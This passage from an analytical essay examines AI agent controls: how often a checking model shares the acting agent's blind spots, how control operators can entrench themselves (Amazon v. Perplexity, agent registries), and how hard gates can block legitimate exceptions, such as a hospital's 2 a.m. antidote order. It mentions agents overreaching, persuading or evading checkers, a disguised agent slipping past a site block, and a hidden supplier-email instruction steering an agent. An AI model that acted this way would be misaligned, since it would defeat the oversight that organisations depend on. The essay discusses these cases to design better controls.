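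The same issue decides how much a second check adds to an existing one. If two checks miss shares a and b of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. Take two models that each miss 17 per cent. If their misses are independent (r = 0), both miss 2.9 per cent. If r is 0.5, both miss 10 per cent, and if r is 1, the second model adds nothing. A crude rule that misses 60 per cent of harmful actions, independently of the model, would also bring the total down to about 10 per cent. It could be as useful as a second model that looks far better on its own.

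Researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture, which suggests using a checking model from another company. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging which of two answers is better were about as correlated across providers as within one. The tasks differ, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but changing provider doesn't guarantee independence. Changing the method doesn't guarantee it either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models made many of the same mistakes.

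These studies compare judges with each other, but for an agent the important overlap is between the mistakes of the model that acts and those of the model that checks it. Anthropic reduces one source of overlap by hiding the agent's messages from the checker, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included those messages and the tools' output, the checker was worse at catching overreach. But hiding the messages can't remove blind spots that come from similar training, and both the agent and the checker were Claude models. The checker missed 17 per cent of real overreaching actions but only 5.7 per cent of synthetic data leaks. Shared blind spots would produce such a gap, but so would real cases being harder to judge.

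People's mistakes overlap with the model's too. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The testers stopped six of those 116, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the model's. Testers and models don't share training data, so some commands probably looked harmless to anyone. A high correlation between two models' mistakes therefore doesn't prove that the models' similarity caused it.

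A decisive experiment would have to distinguish mistakes a model misses because it is similar to the agent from mistakes that are hard for any model to catch. Researchers could collect harmful actions that several models had proposed in real work, have people who knew the users' intentions label them, and test each model as a check on all of the actions, including its own. If models miss about as many of their own mistakes as of other models' mistakes, only the part of Besanson's objection about speed and repeatability remains. If they miss many more of their own, companies should prefer a check from outside the agent's model family, even one with a worse score. If all the models miss the same actions, regardless of which model proposed them, adding another model will help little, and a fixed rule or a limit on the agent's permissions would help more.

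## Entrenchment of those who run the controls

Companies that share a gate or a registry can all lose it at once, and they also depend on whoever runs it. Entrenchment occurs when a control gives its operator a lasting advantage or veto that others cannot easily remove. Even a control that applies the intended rule to every action and never goes down can leave one company deciding which agents may do business.

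Ordinary market success can also last, but it comes from what a company sells. If a marketplace runs a registry of purchasing agents and refuses to list a rival's agent, one way to tell whether it gained from running the registry is to ask what an independent body would have done if it had written and applied the requirements. If that body would also have refused the agent, for example because it leaks passwords, the rival was excluded because of its product's flaws. If it would have listed the agent, the marketplace got its advantage from running the registry.

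### The argument and its weak points

Controls may entrench their operators because someone has to decide which agents a control recognises and on what terms. Meeting those terms has fixed costs, which weigh more on small newcomers than on established companies. Other people then build systems around the control, so leaving it becomes expensive. If the operator also competes with the agents it judges, it has the means and a motive to keep rivals out.

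Some systems need no central decision. Singh and colleagues describe Agent2Agent, a protocol in which each provider publishes a description of its agent, called an Agent Card, at a standard address without needing anyone's approval. The company that receives a request still decides whether to deal with the agent, but if thousands of companies each make that decision separately, none has a veto over the whole market.

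In practice, companies often leave such decisions to a supplier, for example by never looking at its default settings. Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter their traffic, changed its defaults on 15 September 2026. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026), new sites now block agents acting for users on pages that display advertising, unless the owner changes the setting.

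The burden of fixed costs depends on the number and size of sales. If recognition costs 100,000 euros a year in audits, certificates and legal work, an agent that places 10 million orders a year pays one cent per order, while one that places 10,000 pays ten euros. Ten euros is about 0.2% of the purchasing company's typical order of about 4,900 euros, but a third of a household order of 30 euros.

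The terms can also be easy to meet. To publish in the registry for the Model Context Protocol, a developer logs in with an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To use a name based on a web domain, the developer also has to prove control of that domain. A shared registry could save newcomers money, because without one they may have to approach each shop separately.

Some figures suggest that retailers already admit agents by name. HeadTopics' *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German summary of a trade-press story, describes an analysis of 79 large American retailers and 24 agents by a company that sells advertising in AI chatbots. The company read the public files in which websites tell automated visitors where they may go. The number of retailers expressly allowing an agent rose from one in 2024 to six in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Permissions naming a particular agent rose from one to 63, out of 1,896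 possible pairs of retailer and agent. A new agent has no such permissions, however good it is. But these files are only requests, and a retailer that doesn't mention an agent hasn't necessarily blocked it, so the figures measure stated policy, not actual access.

Leaving a control is hard mainly if an agent can't take its name and record elsewhere. If the purchasing company's suppliers know its agent by a name that belongs to one registry, the company has to get every supplier to update its records before moving the agent. If the company owns the name, it can move the agent without telling anyone.

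An operator with its own products has a motive to exclude rivals, but having that motive doesn't make a particular refusal unfair. Where it can, the bank JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that use shared passwords to move customers' money, and its finance chief calls the method "not secure". A bank with no agent of its own would have the same security reason to block them. An operator that competes with no one, such as a government registry, can also become hard to remove.

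### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute with Amazon was Perplexity's decision not to use a string that would have shown Amazon that an agent was active. Amazon could have used that string to block the Assistant.

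*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter, gives Amazon's side of its conflict with Perplexity in support of a legal threat. Amazon dates the conflict to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

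Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's shop while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she applied to AI agents an older principle that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if the user consents. About a week later two appeal judges suspended the injunction (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated it.

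#### Security or the suppression of a rival

Kaba gives several reasons for excluding the agent. Security researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or falling for scams, and Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. The agent might also miss the best price or delivery method, and it didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

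The question of entrenchment arises from the demand to respect Amazon's decisions. Identifying the agent would have done Perplexity little harm if Amazon had used the identification only to watch for fraud. But Amazon had already tried to block the agent, so identifying it would have meant exclusion.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported when the suit began that Perplexity had accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* (The Indian Express) quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with."

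The advertising motive is plausible. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising sales for 2026 at nearly 84 billion dollars, much of it from merchants who pay to rank higher in searches. Amazon also has a legitimate reason to want agents to identify themselves, because a merchant shouldn't have to pay for an advertisement that only software saw. But Amazon could solve that problem by counting agents' ad views separately, without shutting agents out.

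#### What the appeal judges decided

The outcome of the appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Comet runs on the user's machine. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity does not access it. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. Because the law also carries criminal penalties, they resolved any ambiguity against liability. A ruling against Perplexity might have exposed people who shopped with the Assistant to prosecution.

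They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because shoppers who chose to use an agent would blame the agent for a poor purchase and Amazon had offered little evidence of the security risk. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision and said that big companies too often use the anti-hacking law to bully upstarts. The group bases that view on its work advising developers who fear such suits, so the view reflects cases where someone was already worried about the law.

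On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The underlying lawsuit continues.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ if an agent had more autonomy or its maker's servers contacted the website directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims that remain open, including trespass and circumvention of copyright protection.

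Amazon can also still rely on its contract with its customers, because a footnote in the ruling preserves its right to regulate access through terms of service. In an earlier case described in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the data company hiQ won an appeal on the anti-hacking law after collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. LinkedIn then won on breach of contract, and the case ended with 500,000 dollars in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. If Amazon enforced its terms against shoppers, it might exclude an agent by making them afraid to use it.

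Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the ruling beneath McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer, because website operators need the power to refuse visitors in order to fend off attacks but will claim more of that power than they need.

#### What a technical block can still achieve

The ruling removed a legal remedy, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched that month. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), shoppers who use Muse on Amazon see pop-ups saying it violates the terms of use. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's concerns that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said earlier that Muse cannot see passwords and asks users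 to confirm sensitive actions.

Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But when a spokesperson defended the block on Muse, she described an opt-in requirement, which keeps an agent out until the shop agrees, as standard practice in food delivery and online travel. Amazon thus asks others to follow a stricter rule than it follows itself. This is the best evidence that its interests as a competitor affect its terms, though it doesn't show that the security concerns are invented.

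Blocking also works poorly when a site can't tell agents apart. Since any program can send a false user-agent string, the site has to guess from a visitor's behaviour, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Walmart works with Meta, but its tests for human visitors blocked Meta's Muse, which Walmart says it didn't intend. Zillow, a property website, admits that its defences sometimes block agents it allows.

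The evidence so far shows that Amazon decides which agents may enter, competes with some of those it refuses, and holds its own agent to a looser rule. A lasting advantage for Amazon is a forecast. Shoppers still use agents mostly for research, and those who want an agent to buy something can go to Walmart, Best Buy or the many shops that use Shopify. If buying through agents becomes common, the block could drive customers away and reduce Amazon's sales and advertising revenue. Shoppers find it hard to leave Amazon, but mostly because of its range and delivery, which it built long before it blocked any agents. The premise about the difficulty of leaving is therefore the weakest one in this case.

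### Google's abandoned device check

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a standard that would let websites ask a third party to vouch for a visitor's software instead of trusting what the software reports about itself. A web page would ask the browser for proof that it was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The browser would pass the request to an attester, such as the Google Play service on an Android phone, which would examine the device and return a signed statement. The website's server could verify the statement before deciding how to treat the visitor. The engineers wanted to help websites detect fake advertising views, cheating in games and automated account theft.

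Critics, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, saw this as gatekeeping. Anyone could write a browser that followed the public standards, and websites would generally work with it. Under the proposal, a new browser or an unusual operating system might also need a recognised attester to vouch for it. Google makes the most widely used browser and sells advertising on the websites that would have used the check, so it would have been setting terms for its competitors.

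The engineers had foreseen part of this problem. They considered a holdback, under which a small share of visits, chosen regardless of device, would carry no proof. If 5 per cent of genuine customers arrived without proof, a shop that required it would lose those customers, so it would have to keep another way in. But the holdback would also weaken the check against fraud. An attacker using a modified device could pose as one of the visitors without proof, so a bank that had to admit some of those visitors could not refuse every modified device.

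Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps. The predicted entrenchment, in which websites would shut out small browsers, was therefore never tested. The episode is evidence that a gatekeeping design can attract enough opposition to stop it. The same design could be used for agents, with an attester certifying that a request comes from an approved agent running unmodified software. That would prevent the kind of disguise used in the Amazon case, but it would also give the attester a say in which agents can operate commercially.

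### Who runs the registry

Agent registries need the same kind of decision, and different designs assign it to different parties. Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory service where a company lists its agents and sets what they may access. The company's administrators can therefore veto agents in their own workplace, as an employer would want. But the company depends on Microsoft, because the directory ties each agent's identity to the permissions and policies that the company already keeps there.

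*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, most of them at China's internet domain registry, adapts the system that translates web addresses. It puts one authority, the Agent Root, at the top. The Agent Root keeps a list of trusted registries, each registry enrols agents, and programs called resolvers use the list to find them. An agent's full name combines its own name with the registry's suffix, so the owner of abc.com could enrol an agent as abc.com.atiagent.cn.

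If a registry becomes compromised or malicious, the root notifies the resolvers, which can then stop trusting it. This is an efficient defence against a registry that enrols fraudulent agents, but it also means that one decision could remove thousands of unrelated agents from view. An agent that moves to another registry keeps the abc.com part of its name but gets a new full name, so partners who stored the old one have to update it. The prototype handled more than 29,000 searches per second, which shows that the design can be fast but not who should run the root.

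Whoever controls a single root will come under pressure to use it, though they do not have to abuse that position. In late February 2022 Ukraine's government asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the web's address system, to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying that its role was to keep the system working, not to punish anyone.

A federated design spreads the same work over many directories. In the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which Singh and colleagues examined, anyone running a directory server can hold a copy of an agent's record. The service names each record by its digest, a short code calculated from the record's contents that changes if even one character changes. A company can therefore fetch the identical record from any server that holds it, and the owner can switch servers without changing the record's name. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the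 signatures on the records still rely on a partly centralised authority, and mention publishing the signatures on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party runs, as a way to reduce that reliance.

Anyone can also recalculate a record's digest to check whether the registry has altered it. If the registry published its admission rule and the facts about each applicant, anyone could rerun the rule and catch an operator that admitted its own agent on evidence it had rejected from a rival. This would not stop the operator from choosing a rule that suits its own agent, or from listing that agent first in search results.

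| Design | Who can exclude an agent | What happens when an agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Company directory (Microsoft Entra Agent ID) | The company's administrators, within the company | The company has to rebuild its permissions elsewhere |
| Single root (Zhang and colleagues) | Its registry, or the root by dropping the registry | The agent gets a new full name |
| Federation (AGNTCY) | Each directory server, for itself | The record keeps its digest |
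| Recomputable decisions | The operator, but outsiders can detect unequal treatment | This depends on who owns the agent's name |

A few parties can still dominate a system that spreads control among many. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues published in August 2026, covers more than a decade of experience with blockchain communities that make decisions by vote. Votes usually count in proportion to the tokens a member owns, so wealthy members have more power. Members can hand their votes to representatives, which raises participation but concentrates votes among people who are already prominent. Turnout is often low, and many communities keep a small council that can overturn results. A federation of registries that adopted such voting could end up with a few companies in control.

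#### Reputation scores

Some registries may also score agents on their past work, and critics expect such scores to favour incumbents. A common way to score an agent is

score = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of jobs it has done and s the number that went well. An established agent with 9,700 successes in 10,000 jobs scores 0.970. A newcomer with ten flawless jobs scores 11/12, or 0.917, and it needs 32 flawless jobs to overtake. If every buyer picks the agent with the highest score, the newcomer never gets those jobs, even if it is better.

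The lower score is partly fair, since ten jobs are little evidence about an agent. It also keeps an agent with a bad record from getting a good score by registering under a new name. The harm comes from using the score to hand out all the work. A buyer that reserved one order in 100 for a newcomer would give it 32 jobs within 3,200 orders. It is unknown whether large registries will do something like this, so the claim about reputation is a forecast from a simple model.

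### Dependence on the model provider

Companies that supply models may gain a similar hold over those that try to govern agents. A buyer of a finished agent depends on the provider for the hooks that outside checks need. If the provider replaces the model with a version that behaves differently, the buyer has to test its checks again. Anthropic supplies both the agent in Claude Code's auto mode and the model that checks it, and it decides which mode new sessions start in. A rival's better check could be used there only if Anthropic's software called it.

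Providers also have little reason to share control over the models themselves. Allen and colleagues describe an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for training a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported or ran similar research, but none of these efforts has been meaningfully adopted. Allen and colleagues expect incumbent developers to give up control only under regulatory pressure or for a competitive advantage. Outsiders also can't yet verify how a company trained a large model, so even a binding vote would be hard to enforce.

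The dependence is much weaker for checks on what an agent does. If the purchasing company runs its own runtime, SARC's gate can read the amount in a tool call whichever model produced it. The company could switch to another provider, or to a model it runs itself, and the 50,000-euro rule would still apply. It would have more trouble replacing a check that needs the model's plan or reasoning, because the provider decides what form those come in. A company that wants to be able to switch models therefore has a reason to put its most important rules on payments and permissions, even where a check on the plan would catch more.

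### Open standards and the cost of no identification

Defenders of built-in controls can answer that shared ownership is the remedy when a company runs the controls in its own interest. Several technology companies have already given up control of the standards they wrote. In 2025 Google handed Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and later that year Anthropic handed the Model Context Protocol to a new foundation within it. Newcomers can build on these protocols without a licence from a competitor, and a company that dislikes one supplier can switch to another that follows the same standard.

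A common interface lowers fixed costs and makes it easier to leave, but it doesn't guarantee access. A foundation can define how an agent proves its identity, while each shop still decides whether to let the agent in. Amazon's cloud division was a founding backer of the foundation that now owns the Model Context Protocol, yet Amazon's shop still refuses outside agents. Shopify uses a common interface to let compatible agents fill in an order and submit it once the buyer confirms. Its checkout tools return control to the buyer when the shop needs to verify who is paying.

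Large companies would keep their advantage even if agents carried no identification. If sites can't tell a careful agent from a fraudulent one, they will treat both as suspects, as Walmart's tests did with Muse. A company of Meta's size can negotiate a way around such tests, but a small developer often can't. Sites would also have nobody to hold responsible when an agent misbehaves, and no way to block one bad agent without blocking others. These are strong reasons to have some form of identification, though it raises privacy problems, but they don't justify letting sites refuse an identified agent for any reason at all.

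In the position paper *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predict that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's agents, those agents will increase surveillance and make it harder to leave their platforms. They want agents that users control and that act in their users' interests. They recommend public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting agents, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

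Their proposal would only partly help with the Amazon case. A rule against shutting out competitors might have required Amazon to admit any agent that met published security requirements, which is close to the independent body imagined above. But an agent made by a rival of the platform isn't necessarily loyal to its user. Comet's Assistant takes its instructions from Perplexity's servers, and Perplexity has its own business interests. Kaba's complaint that the agent may not find the best price applies to any agent whose maker could earn a commission from a shop. Users can't easily test this, since they don't see the offers the agent passed over. A public body could test agents for loyalty and certify them, but it would then be deciding which agents to recognise and on what terms.

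## Rules that cannot be seen, disputed or broken

Contestability is the ability of people bound by a rule to see it, dispute it, and get it changed or be excused from it. Controls on AI agents can remove this ability in several ways. People may not know that a rule applies to them, for example if a purchasing agent reports that a supplier is "unavailable" when a control actually rejected the order. They may know about the rule but have nobody to appeal to. Or they may be unable to break the rule and justify doing so afterwards, because the software blocks them.

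A lack of contestability stops people harmed by a wrong rule from doing anything about it, whereas a specification error makes the rule wrong. Rules can also lack contestability without entrenchment. For example, a hospital that gains nothing from its purchasing gate can still leave staff no way to dispute a refusal.

### An emergency order at 2 a.m.

Suppose a hospital uses the purchasing agent with SARC's rules. At 2 a.m. twelve people arrive with the same poisoning, and the hospital has run out of the antidote. Each patient needs a dose that costs 5,000 euros, and a supplier the hospital has used for years can deliver within the hour. The night pharmacist tells the agent to order twelve doses. The order comes to 60,000 euros, so the gate suspends it and the router sends it to the purchasing managers, who are asleep. At 2.10 the reversibility window closes and the software refuses the order.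 The refusal ends the agent's run, so the agent doesn't suggest another way.

A pharmacist who knew the limit and split the order in two would get the antidote, while one who asked for everything at once would not.

Under a written rule with the same limit, the pharmacist could phone the supplier, order twelve doses in the hospital's name and email the manager to explain why. In the morning the manager could approve the purchase, reprimand her or, if she had invented the emergency, dismiss her. The manager would also learn that the hospital needs someone on call at night. The personal risk of breaking the rule openly discourages the pharmacist from doing it for trivial reasons.

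Whether the gate takes this option away depends on the hospital's other controls. The rule is written for software, and if the pharmacist can still phone the supplier, it binds only the agent and delays her by ten minutes. But if the supplier accepts only orders with a number from the hospital's purchasing system, and the system issues numbers only for orders that pass the gate, the rule binds her as firmly as the agent. If the hospital instead pays only invoices that match an approved order, the doses can arrive that night and the manager can approve the order before the invoice is due. Both designs catch an agent that emails an order to get around the gate, but the payment check does so when a person can still make an exception.

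### Perfect enforcement

Legal scholars debated rules that cannot be broken before anyone applied them to agents. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, describes three ways of controlling people through devices that only their makers can change, and can change remotely. Preemption designs out forbidden conduct in advance, as a pre-action gate does. A specific injunction changes a device that people already own. Surveillance reports what people do with the device, much like an agent's trace.

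Zittrain's main example of a specific injunction is a patent dispute between TiVo, which made digital video recorders, and the satellite television company EchoStar. In August 2006 a court in Marshall, Texas, gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes in customers' homes. The court could order this because the boxes regularly contacted EchoStar for updates. An appeal had put the order on hold when Zittrain wrote. If EchoStar had complied, viewers would have lost their recordings over a dispute they had no part in. Users of a commercial agent face a similar risk, because the provider can tighten a check overnight.

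Zittrain objects that stronger enforcement also enforces mistakes more strongly. The US government once sponsored a service that helped Iranians get around their government's internet filters. The service's own pornography filter blocked every site with "ass" in its name, including usembassy.state.gov.

He also argues that preemption takes a choice away from the people a rule protects. Copyright owners sometimes leave unauthorised clips online because the clips are good publicity, and software that blocked every clip would remove that option. In the hospital, the approval rule protects the purchasing manager's control over spending. She would presumably have waived it for twelve poisoned patients, but she was asleep when the gate enforced it.

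Gates also leave no room for mercy. Zittrain draws on the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen, who separates conduct rules, which tell people how to behave, from decision rules, which tell judges how to treat people who misbehave. A law can threaten a harsh penalty, and a judge can still go easy on someone who acted under duress. "No large orders without approval" is a conduct rule and the manager's habit of forgiving real emergencies is a decision rule, but a gate has a single rule that serves both purposes.

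#### Does it matter if software cannot disobey?

Disobedience can reveal that a rule is bad, because someone who breaks the rule and defends doing so can point to a case that its author did not foresee. If nobody can break the rule, no such case arises. Zittrain notes that film and television companies at first opposed the video recorder but later earned substantial revenue from video rentals. If they had been able to block the recorder by technical means at the start, they would have missed that revenue without ever knowing it.

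Zittrain also makes a moral argument that in a completely controlled environment, nobody can tell whether someone's behaviour expresses their character or just their circumstances. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has raised a similar concern about technologies that make an action technically impossible instead of forbidding it.

However, an agent is not a citizen, and a hospital has good reason to want software that cannot disobey. The moral argument therefore applies only to the pharmacist, and only if the gate also restricts her.

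The argument about learning applies less strongly to agents, because the trace records refusals. A manager can find the refused antidote order the next morning and change the rule. But the trace contains only the requests that people made. After a few refusals, staff may stop asking, and the trace will then show fewer refusals even though the rule is just as bad.

Zittrain acknowledges several counterarguments. People who dislike a law can work to repeal it instead of hoping for lax enforcement, and almost nobody would defend the freedom to commit murder. A traffic camera also treats drivers alike, whatever their race or wealth. Three legal scholars, Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng, wanted more regulation by architecture because it was less discriminatory or more effective (Stanford CIS, 2010). These arguments are convincing for a ban on sanctioned suppliers, which a hospital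 doesn't want a tired pharmacist to reconsider at night. They are weaker for the approval rule, which is meant to get a manager's judgement, because at 2 a.m. the software refuses the order without anyone's judgement.

### Four dysfunctions

Mulligan and Bamberger (2018) offer a broader critique in *Saving Governance-By-Design*. They define governance-by-design as the purposeful use of technology to embed values, and believe it is becoming a central way of making policy. They mainly worry that it hides political choices, because once engineers have built a choice into a product, people come to see it as a fact about the world rather than a political decision. From four disputes over technology design, they derive four recurring dysfunctions and propose four "rules of engagement" in response.

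| Dysfunction | Rule of engagement |
|---|---|
| Overbroad technical fixes cannot balance competing interests or adapt to change | Design with modesty and restraint, to preserve flexibility |
| One value or a few crowd out others, especially human rights | Privilege human and public rights |
| Agencies, legislatures and courts lack technical expertise and suitable procedures | Give regulators broad authority, competence and expertise |
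| Decisions that affect the public happen in private, or seem inevitable and apolitical | Keep policymaking public |

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a court case in which these problems combined. Wisconsin used a program called COMPAS in sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or commit another crime. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly over how it treated gender, which Wisconsin does not allow as a sentencing factor. The state replied that the program assessed men and women in the same way but compared each person with a group of their own gender. The case reached Wisconsin's highest court, and no judge established how the program used gender.

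In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such assessments was "a serious constitutional question". But he advised the Court against taking this case because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the Court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the question, and all the evidence suggested that the state had left it to the vendor. Loomis used his right to appeal, but he couldn't effectively dispute the rule because nobody in court could describe it.

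#### Do they apply to agent controls?

**Inflexible fixes.** Agent controls are easier to change than the technologies Mulligan and Bamberger had in mind. *The Right to Vote Securely* describes how the Help America Vote Act of 2002, passed after the disputed presidential election of 2000, led to the widespread adoption of electronic voting machines that were generally less secure than the equipment they replaced. Officials who regret such a choice have to buy new machines, whereas a hospital can raise its approval limit by editing a file. But Besanson's procedure, which protects the rule from careless edits, requires several departments to sign off on every change, so the hospital can't raise the limit at 2 a.m., when none of them is at work.

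Governance rules can strongly favour one value over others. Besanson's example costs, 1 unit for a wrong block and 100 for a missed violation, are costs to the organisation that runs the agent. Refusing twelve doses of antidote would count as one wrong block, the same as refusing a box of printer paper. The hospital could assign a higher cost to blocking medical orders, but only if someone thinks of the patients when writing the rule.

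**Regulators without the right tools.** Some kinds of check are harder for regulators to assess than others. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes how the Basel II banking rules required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators need less technical capacity to audit SARC's rules, because an audit of the trace doesn't involve the AI model. A check that relies on another model's judgement, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, raises the Basel problem again. Researchers at Georgetown Law (2025) suggest changing the regulators as well, for instance by letting them experiment.

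The complaint that public choices are being made in private has more force when one supplier sets a default for many organisations, as Anthropic did with auto mode, than when a hospital sets its own purchasing limit. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for networks of agents across the internet, argues that rules should come from open processes that include everyone affected, not from whoever controls the infrastructure.

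That proposal recommends several voting schemes but reports that they have failed in practice. In quadratic voting, for example, casting n votes costs n² credits, which limits the influence of wealthy voters. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes. If they split the credits evenly among ten fake accounts, each account can cast three votes, for a total of 30. The proposal also calls for a guaranteed right to leave a network, which would help a hospital that disliked its registry but not a pharmacist waiting for an answer.

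#### Hard to evade, easy to change

Mulligan and Bamberger's first rule appears to conflict with SARC. They want designers to leave contested choices about values at the "least fixed point of technical intervention", so that debate can continue, whereas Besanson, in SARC, prefers to put rules where they are hardest to avoid.

The conflict mostly disappears if rules are hard for the agent to evade but not hard for people to change. The hospital can put its gate in the ordering tool, where the agent can't avoid it, and store the 50,000-euro limit in a settings file that the purchasing director can edit. A second setting can control what happens when nobody answers. That choice is much more open to dispute than the limit, since refusing is sensible for office furniture and dangerous for antidotes. In the 2 a.m. case, the hospital had applied a single choice to everything it buys.

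### Are coded rules easier to inspect?

Defenders of built-in controls can reply that a coded rule is much easier to inspect than a person's discretion. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that a runtime that logs decisions and enforces budgets gives regulators natural places to inspect, and that an explicit statement of what an agent may do makes meaningful certification possible. It also warns that badly designed systems can hide behaviour or become hard to modify once people depend on them.

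The reply is right about rules like the hospital's. Three facts fully explain why the pharmacist's order was refused: it came to 60,000 euros, the limit was 50,000, and nobody had answered by 2.10. If the software shows her this explanation, she can point out what is wrong with it. A manager who approves friends' orders and delays everyone else's leaves no such explanation.

But people can inspect a rule only if they have access to it. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which researchers requested public records about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies were using in 23 US states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development, and most of the agencies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve. A company that buys a finished agent may also lack access to the rules built into it.

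Users of commercial agents sometimes learn about refusals. Claude Code users can run a command by hand after auto mode blocks it, and Amazon uses pop-ups to tell shoppers that Meta's agent violates Amazon's terms. People can still do the task themselves in both cases, but that is not an appeal, in which someone with authority over the rule would reconsider it. There is little published evidence on how many commercial agents offer appeals or how often appeals succeed.

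Mulligan and Bamberger go beyond appeals and propose contestable design, in which a system shows the value choices built into it and lets users question and adjust them during normal work. HunchLab, a program for planning police patrols, for example, lets each community set how serious it considers each type of crime. A contestable purchasing agent would show the pharmacist the limit and the countdown at 2 a.m., and let her state that the order is for emergency treatment. The difficulty is deciding how the software should respond to that statement.

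### Letting people make exceptions

The most direct remedy is an emergency override. The pharmacist declares an emergency, the order goes out at once and a manager reviews it in the morning. This restores roughly what an employee could do under a written rule.

Let g be the share of overrides that are genuine emergencies, H the harm from refusing a genuine one and D the damage from letting an unjustified order through. The override is worth having if

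g > D / (D + H)

If H is ten times D, it is worthwhile as long as more than one use in eleven is genuine. For twelve poisoned patients, H is far more than ten times D.

However, g may fall as people get used to the override. A department that finds the approval queue slow may start calling its orders urgent. If every large order went through the override, the gate would become an audit after the fact and prevent no purchases. The hospital can limit the damage by allowing overrides only for medical supplies from suppliers it already knows, and by not letting them lift the ban on sanctioned suppliers.

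The agent must not be able to trigger the override itself, because an agent that works around refusals would soon declare emergencies to get past them. Requiring a named person to trigger it helps, but that person may still rely on reasons the agent supplies. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes the agent report an urgent shortage, the pharmacist may in good faith confirm an emergency that doesn't exist.

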